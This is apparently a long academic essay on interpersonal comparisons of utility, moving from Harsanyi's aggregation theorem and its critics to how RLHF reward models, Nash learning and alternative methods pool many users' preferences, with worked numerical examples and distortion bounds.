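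Greaves's reply works well for Clara, because ordinary beliefs about welfare fit both the logarithm and the square root. It works less well for Gus, who loves risk and whose VNM utility is the square of his income. On that scale, an extra £1,000 a year does him nearly nine times as much good when he has £90,000 as when he has £10,000. Greaves herself counts it as a platitude that money usually helps people more when they are poor. So for Gus, the VNM scale conflicts with ordinary usage rather than just making it more precise.

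She could answer that her version of the theorem uses rankings of lotteries by how good they are for a person, and these may differ from the person's preferences. Perhaps Gus's gambles are bad for him. But an observer who starts from choices would then have to decide which of Gus's gambles are good for him before measuring his welfare.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark has since accepted that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still finds their defence of Harsanyi inadequate on normative grounds.

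### Fairness and equality

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the overall ranking follows expected utility. Suppose the course has one place, and giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben. Under expected utility, tossing a coin for it must be exactly as good as giving it to Ann, because the average of two equal values is the same value. Yet the toss seems better, because it gives Ben a fair chance. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this criticism from Diamond to Sen's 1970 work and notes that Harsanyi responded in 1975.

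A defender of expected utility can argue that if the toss is better than either result, we should want to toss again every time the coin lands. But fairness may require only that Ben had a chance, which one toss gives him.

Another defence is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that "Ann wins the toss" and "Ann gets the place through favouritism" are different outcomes with different values. But if Ann and Ben care only about who gets the place, both are indifferent between these outcomes, and unanimity requires the overall ranking to place them equally. The finer description therefore helps only if unfair treatment is bad for Ben in itself, which is plausible but may not show in his choices.

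People who value equal results, and not just equal chances, have more reason to reject unanimity about lotteries. Suppose Ann and Ben could have part-time places that are worth 0.4 to each of them. Both would rather toss a coin for one full-time place, because the toss is worth 0.5 to each. But whoever wins, one of them will end up with 1 and the other with 0, and someone who cares enough about equality will think that worse than 0.4 each. Greaves cites an argument by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that we should decide as we would with full information, which here means choosing the part-time places. But this would overrule both Ann and Ben about a risk that affects nobody else.

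### Agreement based on different beliefs

Unanimity is least convincing when people agree only because they hold different beliefs about the facts. Suppose Ann and Ben want to bet on the weather. If the summer is wet, Ann gains 10 units of utility and Ben loses 10; if it is dry, the reverse happens. Each also pays a fee worth 1 unit. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of a wet summer and Ben thinks there is an 80% chance of a dry one, so each expects to gain 5 units. But if their units are comparable and count equally, together they lose 2 units whatever the weather.

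Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that people are the authority on their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. Harsanyi's original theorem avoids the problem because everyone knows the probabilities in each lottery. We could require unanimity only for lotteries whose probabilities people agree on, such as coin tosses. The proof with the training course used only lotteries of this kind, so the weighted sum still follows. But an observer who applied the sum to a flood defence or a new medicine would still have to decide whose probabilities to use.

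### What the theorems add to people's choices

If we accept Harsanyi's assumptions and treat VNM utility as a measure of welfare, choices between lotteries determine almost everything. For n people with sufficiently varied preferences, they leave only the n − 1 ratios between the people's weights unknown, which for Ann and Ben is a single number.

Some conclusions don't depend on the weights a and b. If part-time places are worth 0.4 to each person, their overall value is 0.4(a + b). The larger of a and b is at least 0.5(a + b), so giving a full place to the person with the larger weight is always better, whoever that is. Their preferences among outcomes that involve no risk couldn't have shown this, because each would rather have a part-time place than see the other get the full one. The conclusion depends on unanimity, which people who value equality reject in this case.

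If the part-time places are worth 0.6 to each person, they are the best option when neither person's weight is more than 1.5 times the other's. Otherwise, the full place should go to whoever has the larger weight. An observer can work out these limits from Ann's and Ben's choices, but needs a comparison between their gains to know where the true ratio of their weights falls.

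## How reward models combine many people's choices

A developer who trains one chatbot for many users has to weigh their preferences against one another, just as someone choosing between Ann and Ben does. Reward models do this weighing automatically. Suppose 60% of users prefer reply A to reply B by 2 units of utility, the other 40% prefer B by 4, and everyone chooses as the Bradley-Terry model describes, with a noise scale β of 1:

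| | Share of users | Utility of A minus utility of B | How often they pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 2 | 88.1% |
| Minority | 40% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.4 on average | 53.6% |

The developer pools the labels and fits one score for each reply. A wins 53.6% of the comparisons, so its best-fitting score is higher than B's by ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14, even though B has the higher average utility.

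The error comes from the shape of the logistic function. An option preferred by 2 units wins 88% of comparisons, and doubling the preference to 4 adds only 10 percentage points. Each member of the minority cares twice as much as each member of the majority but counts for only about a quarter more, measured by how far their choices depart from an even split. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a more extreme case. If 70% of users prefer A by 1 unit, A wins at least 51% of comparisons however strongly the other 30% prefer B, so there is no limit to how much average utility the developer can lose by choosing A.

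*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that later training can magnify small errors such as this score gap of 0.14. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply. Training raises the probability of A to 81% if λ, the coefficient that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, is 0.1, and to 99.9% if λ is 0.02.

Even if the developer knew who gave each label, they could not reliably tell which option has the higher average utility. Suppose each person had compared A and B thousands of times. The developer could fit separate scores for everyone, find gaps of 2 and −4, and correctly conclude that B has the higher average. But suppose instead that the minority prefer B by only 2 units and have a noise scale β of 2, so they choose more consistently for a gap of a given size. The product of β and the gap is still 4, so they still pick A 1.8% of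 the time. The labels are the same as before, with or without names, but average utility now favours A by 0.4.

A developer cannot distinguish these two populations with any amount of labelled data. Concluding that B is better requires assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Giving everyone a β of 1 is therefore an interpersonal comparison of utility. It treats the difference in utility at which Ann picks the better reply 73% of the time as equal to the difference at which Ben does.

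### Why pooled scores follow a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when there are more than two replies, pooled fitting ranks them by their Borda count. In an election under the Borda rule, a candidate gets a point from each voter for every candidate that the voter ranks lower. In a set of comparisons, a reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other replies.

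To see why, write p(a, b) for the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins, and r for the fitted scores. If the model predicted too few wins for a reply, raising that reply's score would improve the fit, and if it predicted too many, lowering the score would. At the best fit, therefore, predicted and actual wins match for every reply a:

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b).

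The left side increases with a reply's score and the right side increases with its Borda count, so scores and Borda counts rank the replies in the same order. This follows if every pair is equally likely to be compared and the model can give each reply any score.

Five people's utilities for three replies show what can go wrong. Everyone here chooses without error.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
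| Utility for each of three people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for each of the other two | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A has by far the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B gets the highest score, because it always beats C. The best-fitting score for B is about 0.3 above A's, which implies that A wins 42% of its comparisons with B, but A actually wins 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when, as here, the majority picks the reply with the higher average utility in every pair.

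They also show that pooled fitting replaces each person's utility for a reply with the reply's percentile, the share of replies that the person likes less. A move from a person's 50th percentile to their 60th then counts the same for everyone. This is an interpersonal comparison too, and it is open to Hausman's objection that nobody can say how many options lie above or below a given one. The replies in a dataset can be counted, but they are only the ones the developer happened to include.

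Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms the rest. But Siththaranjan and colleagues do not think extreme preferences should always get more weight, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

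The same thing happens when labellers follow different instructions. In one public dataset from Anthropic, people picked the more helpful reply for some comparisons and the less harmful one for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

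Their own method, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores, which is wide when people judge the reply very differently. The developer can then train the chatbot on a score near the bottom of the range. With one version, the jailbreak rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below the 68.2% of the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label. This safeguard is useful when the developer wants to avoid anything that some labellers strongly reject. It would work badly in the Pell Grant example, because information that most users find unhelpful and a few find vital would also get a low score.

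### Which voting axioms fail

In the example with five people, the reward model's ranking breaks two conditions that many theorists want a voting rule to meet. The first is that an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes should win. The second is Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. If the developer deletes C from the dataset, A wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and gets the higher score, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

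People can also gain by lying. If the three who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B wins only 40% of its comparisons on average, C wins 50%, and A ranks first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that labellers who understood this would have a reason to misreport their preferences.

According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the Borda rule satisfies two basic conditions, monotonicity and Pareto efficiency. Monotonicity means that moving an option up in people's rankings never lowers it in the combined ranking. Pareto efficiency means that if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking places it higher.

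However, a real reward model cannot score each reply independently, because it calculates scores from features that replies share. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Luise Ge and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry fitting can violate Pareto efficiency when rewards are weighted sums of such features.

Suppose a reply's score depends only on its number of jokes and its clarity. Three quarters of people like jokes and one quarter dislike them. Everyone likes clarity, but so mildly that the jokes always decide their choice. In one pair, the replies differ by a single joke, and 75% of people pick the funnier reply, so the best-fitting weight for a joke is ln 3, or about 1.1. In another pair, one reply has three more jokes and is also three units clearer, and again 75% pick it. Three jokes and three units of clarity must therefore also add up to 1.1, which gives each unit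 of clarity a weight of about −0.73. The model would give a reply a lower score for being clearer, although everyone prefers clarity.

Enough direct comparisons of clear and unclear replies would correct this, and large neural networks can represent much more than a weighted sum of two features. The example shows that the failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how often real reward models reject something everybody wants.

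### How much average utility a method can lose

A ranking error may reduce utility very little if the two replies are nearly equally good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) therefore measures the size of the loss, using a quantity from voting theory called distortion. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of that best average.

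The model assumes that every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each reply and that all users have the same β. The developer has unlimited comparisons but may have only one from each user. The opening example fits this model if we divide its utilities by 4 and multiply β by 4, which leaves people's choices unchanged. If each person's less preferred reply is worth 0 to them, A has an average utility of 0.3 and B has 0.4, so choosing A gives a ratio of 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33.

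The logistic curve relating a reply's advantage in utility to its chance of being chosen is steepest where two replies are equally good and flattens as the difference grows. In pooled data, many weak preferences can therefore outweigh a few strong ones, and the reply with the lower average utility can win more often. If the curve were a straight line, the pooled win rate would depend only on the average advantage, so the reply with the higher average utility would win more often.

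Gölz and colleagues turn this into a limit on what any method can achieve. Suppose β is 4.6, which means that someone choosing between a reply worth 1 to them and a reply worth 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time. There are many replies, and one of them is special:

| | Share of users | Utility of the special reply | Utility of every other reply | How often they pick the special reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
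| Minority | 18.7% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Majority | 81.3% | 0 | 0.1 | 38.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.187 on average | 0.081 on average | 50% |

Any two of the other replies also split the comparisons evenly, because everyone likes them equally. Every pair in the dataset is therefore a tie, so a method can find the special reply only by luck, although its average utility is 2.3 times as high as that of the others. As the majority's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards 0, the ratio rises to

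D(β) = β / (4σ(β) − 2).

D(β) is the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest point divided by its average slope over the range of possible differences, which is about β/2 for large β. When each user supplies one comparison and there are many replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(β). When users supply several comparisons each, a method could in principle use how one person's answers relate to each other. But the limit still applies to any method that rarely picks a reply that loses to every other reply, which includes most sensible voting rules.

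The limit gets worse as people make fewer mistakes, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they prefer one reply to another.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, achieves the best possible distortion. It trains a chatbot, without scoring replies, to win on average at least half of its comparisons against any other chatbot. Each chatbot gives each possible reply with some probability, and a random user picks between one reply from each. Developers can train the chatbot this way by having it compete against itself.

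For the five people in the earlier table, the answer is to always give A, because A beats both B and C. For Ann, Ben and Clara, whose votes formed a cycle, the answer is to give A, B and C a third of the time each, because a mix that favored one option would lose to the option that beats it. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

The proof that it achieves the limit is short. Write U(x) for the average utility of chatbot x's replies and ℓ for the average slope of the logistic function between 0 and β, which is (σ(β) − ½)/β. Because the curve is never steeper than 1/4, Gölz and colleagues can show that for any two chatbots x and y,

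(share of comparisons that x wins) − ½ ≤ β(U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)).

Let x be the chatbot from Nash learning and y the one with the highest average utility. Since x wins at least half of the comparisons, the right side can't be negative. U(y) is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times U(x), and 1/(4ℓ) equals D(β).

Ordinary RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues first consider training that may move the chatbot as far from its starting point as it likes. RLHF then always picks the reply with the highest Borda count, and its distortion is at most the square of D(β):

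| β | Chance of picking a reply worth 0 over a reply worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF with no limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

They also show that, for large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, or twice that of Nash learning. In their model, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF, and so do leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank chatbots by fitting the same formula to users' votes.

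These are worst cases, and Nash learning doesn't always do better. In the opening example, it also gives everyone A, because A wins 53.6% of comparisons. Kim and colleagues note that it fails monotonicity, so moving an option up in people's rankings can make the chatbot give it less often.

### When training must stay close to the starting model

Developers normally limit how far training can move a chatbot, and RLHF can then do much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three replies, a, b and c. With β at 5, a version of it looks like this:

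| | Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97.5% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 2.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 100% | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

Nearly everyone likes c best. Suppose almost all of the comparisons in the dataset are between c and one of the other replies. Both a and b nearly always lose, but b wins slightly more often (3.1% of the time, compared with 3.0% for a) because the minority prefer it so strongly. The reward model therefore scores c highest, then b, then a. Reply a would beat b in 71% of direct comparisons, but the dataset contains too few of these to affect the scores.

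This makes no difference if training can make the chatbot say c. But if the starting model almost never says c and the limit on drift prevents training from changing that, training favors b over a, even though b has about an eighth of a's average utility. At β = 10, a minority of 0.016% is enough to produce the same mistake, and a's average utility is then over 600 times b's. In general, the loss can grow exponentially with β. It has no upper bound if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently, as when some pairings come up much more often than others. Chatbot Arena, for instance, deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

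Nash learning keeps its guarantee of D(β) throughout, because it compares the chatbot only with others that training could actually have reached.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, replied in 2026 that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model gives, and is not inherent in RLHF. They analysed a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme scores before training. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to β and is within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. They describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

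This seems a fair defence of RLHF when people compare replies that the starting model itself wrote. It is less reassuring for a developer who reuses a public dataset of other chatbots' replies, because the trouble in the example with a, b and c came from comparisons with a reply that the model hardly ever gave.

### The comparison inside the bounds

A distortion of 2.34 depends on assumptions about how people's utilities compare, as well as on the training method (RLHF or Nash learning). Assuming that everyone has the same β gives their utilities a common unit, which rules out the population in which the minority had a noise scale of 2. Assuming that utilities range from 0 to 1 gives them a common zero. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utility for every reply wouldn't change their choices, but in the opening example it would lower the ratio of B's average utility to A's from 0.4/0.3 (1.33) to 0.9/0.8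 (1.13).

Gölz and colleagues let a person's utilities cover only part of that range, whereas the zero-one rule makes everyone's utilities fill it. Someone may value every reply at between 0.4 and 0.5, and because everyone shares the same β, their less consistent choices would show how little they care which reply they get. The bounds therefore account for differences in strength of preference, provided that people who choose less consistently do care less. If some labellers are merely careless, the average utility that the bounds apply to gives them too little weight.

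### Ways to combine preferences differently

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to ordinary pooling. In the opening example, where the only replies are A and B, they would have these results:

| Method | What users get | How it compares people |
|---|---|---|
| Sign estimator | A for everyone | Assumes the same noise scale for everyone and tastes spread evenly around the average |
| Population-proportional alignment | A about 54% of the time, B about 46% | Doesn't compare utilities; gives every first choice equal weight |
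| Groupwise learning, if the groups match people's tastes | A for the majority, B for the minority | Needs no comparison between these groups |
| Separate model for each user | A for the majority, B for the minority | Needs no comparison unless the developer combines the models |
| Rescaling each annotator's scores | A for everyone | Assumes everyone's utilities are equally spread out |

**The sign estimator.** Aouad and colleagues analyze a common statistical setting in which a person's utility is a weighted sum of a reply's features and the feature differences between replies follow a normal distribution. They show that ordinary fitting gives a reward model an average of everyone's weights, but counts people more if their choices vary more. Someone who picks the same kind of reply nearly every time, perhaps because they care a great deal, therefore counts for less than they should.

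The sign estimator changes the training penalty so that only the direction of each label matters. The resulting scores agree with as many labels as possible but need not reproduce the win rates. In the example with five people, it correctly ranks A above B and B above C, because a majority prefers the better reply in each pair.

The sign estimator recovers the right order if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes a reply 3 units more than average, somebody else likes it 3 units less. Under symmetry, two replies with the same average utility have a pooled win rate of exactly 50%, and if the averages differ, the reply with the higher one wins more than half the time. The sign estimator picks the wrong reply in the opening example, which isn't symmetric because 60% of users are 2.4 units above the average difference and 40% are 3.6 units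 below it.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, survey answers from real Americans and asked how likely each person would be to prefer one reply to another. The sign estimator ranked 8% of pairs differently from the simulated population's average utility, compared with 12% for ordinary fitting, even though the simulated tastes were not symmetric. It also did better than a method that sorts users into two, three or five groups and fits a reward model to each.

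The result is encouraging, but the researchers calculated the true utilities by assuming that all 200 people had the same noise scale. If real people differ in how carefully they choose, the sign estimator can at best recover an average that gives careful people more weight. It also recovers only the order of average utilities. Its error shrinks slowly, and in the main theorem, halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

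**Population-proportional alignment.** Kim and colleagues want a model's chance of giving each reply to reflect the share of people who like that reply best. Their approach avoids utilities. They object that RLHF and Nash learning can both give everyone reply A when barely more than half of people prefer it to reply B, and that a tiny change in opinion can switch the result to B.

The simplest way to achieve this is to pick a person at random and give the reply they rank first. Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to apply this rule. Suppose half the population ranks reply A above B above C, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair is tied, and A and C are each the favourite of half the people. Now suppose half ranks B above A above C, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair is still tied, but the favourites are now B and C.

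Kim and colleagues use the data to work out what share of people could rank each reply first. They then design a chatbot that gives each reply with a probability of at least some fixed fraction of its share. Their method also limits what people can gain by lying. A group can be certain of getting its favourite reply only if it makes up the whole population.

This approach ignores strength of preference, and because it looks only at first choices, it may also neglect a compromise that everyone finds nearly as good as their favourite. Kim and colleagues offer a setting that shifts the chatbot towards whichever option beats each of the others in a majority vote, which would sometimes favour the compromise. Proportionality also suits some questions better than others. If 5% of labellers prefer a reply that recommends a dangerous dose, the chatbot should not recommend that dose 5% of the time.

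**Groupwise guarantees.** A chatbot with user accounts doesn't have to give everyone the same reply. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) assumes that the developer knows which groups each user belongs to, such as parents or people over 60. If half of users value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, and the other half value them the other way round, any single policy for all users gives an average utility of 0.5. Giving each half the reply it prefers raises the average to 1, and nobody has to decide whose preference is stronger.

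Groups usually overlap. A parent over 60, for example, belongs to at least two groups but can receive only one reply. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm keeps one set of reply probabilities for each group, because 20 groups can form over a million combinations and there would soon be too little data to solve the problem separately for each. The algorithm gives each user a mixture of the sets for their groups, and updates all of those sets after each comparison. With enough data, no single policy beats the chatbot by more than a small margin among the members of any group.

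That guarantee requires no assumption about utilities. Brodkey and colleagues turn it into a guarantee about average utility by assuming a shared β and utilities between 0 and 1. The distortion is then at most D(β) for every group at once. If a group's members share a favourite reply, and the limit on drift allows the chatbot to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The guarantees are weaker for small groups, which supply fewer comparisons.

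One test of the groupwise algorithm used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with training limited to one simulated comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.08 with the groupwise algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning applied to the whole population. Serving the four coffees at random achieved 1.12, so this group fared better with random choices than with a single policy learned for everyone. In a second test, a language model played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.07 with the groupwise algorithm, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with random answers.

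Both tests treat ratings as utilities that can be compared across people, so someone who rates everything highly counts as better off than someone who rates harshly. Brodkey and colleagues describe the studies as exploratory, and they chose the coffee groups partly by looking at some of the data. The large gap between the methods is still good evidence that knowing people's groups can help.

A developer can train a separate reward model for each user. With enough comparisons from one person, the developer can learn that person's preferences without deciding how they compare with anyone else's. But most users supply few comparisons, so researchers such as Chanwoo Park and colleagues use some users' data to help train other users' models, or group similar users together. Both methods rely on the assumption that these users' tastes have a similar structure.

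Personal models also can't settle questions that need one answer for everybody, such as which version of a chatbot to release as the default. A developer who averages the models has to choose a unit for each person's scores, which amounts to choosing the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left undetermined. Some researchers, including Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, instead maximise the reward of the worst-off group of users. But the zero point of each group's scores is arbitrary, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores could stop it from counting as the worst off without changing any of its predicted choices.

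**Rescaling.** Another option is to fit scores for each annotator and divide them by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did with sums of money. This removes any effect of the noise scale. If Ben's β is twice Ann's, his fitted scores are twice as spread out as they would be with her β, and the division cancels the doubling.

But rescaling also cancels any real difference in how much people care. Like the other range and variance rules, it depends on which replies are on the list. With only A and B to compare, rescaling makes every user's gap the same size, so the 60% who prefer A outweigh the 40% who prefer B. Suppose the list also includes a reply C, which the majority detest and place 6 units below B, and which the minority like exactly as much as A. C spreads out the majority's utilities, so rescaling shrinks their preference for A over B to 0.59, while the minority's preference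 for B over A becomes 2.12. Weighted by group size, B wins by 0.85 to 0.35. Including C in the dataset therefore changes which of the other two replies everyone gets, even though C is nobody's favourite and the chatbot might never say it.
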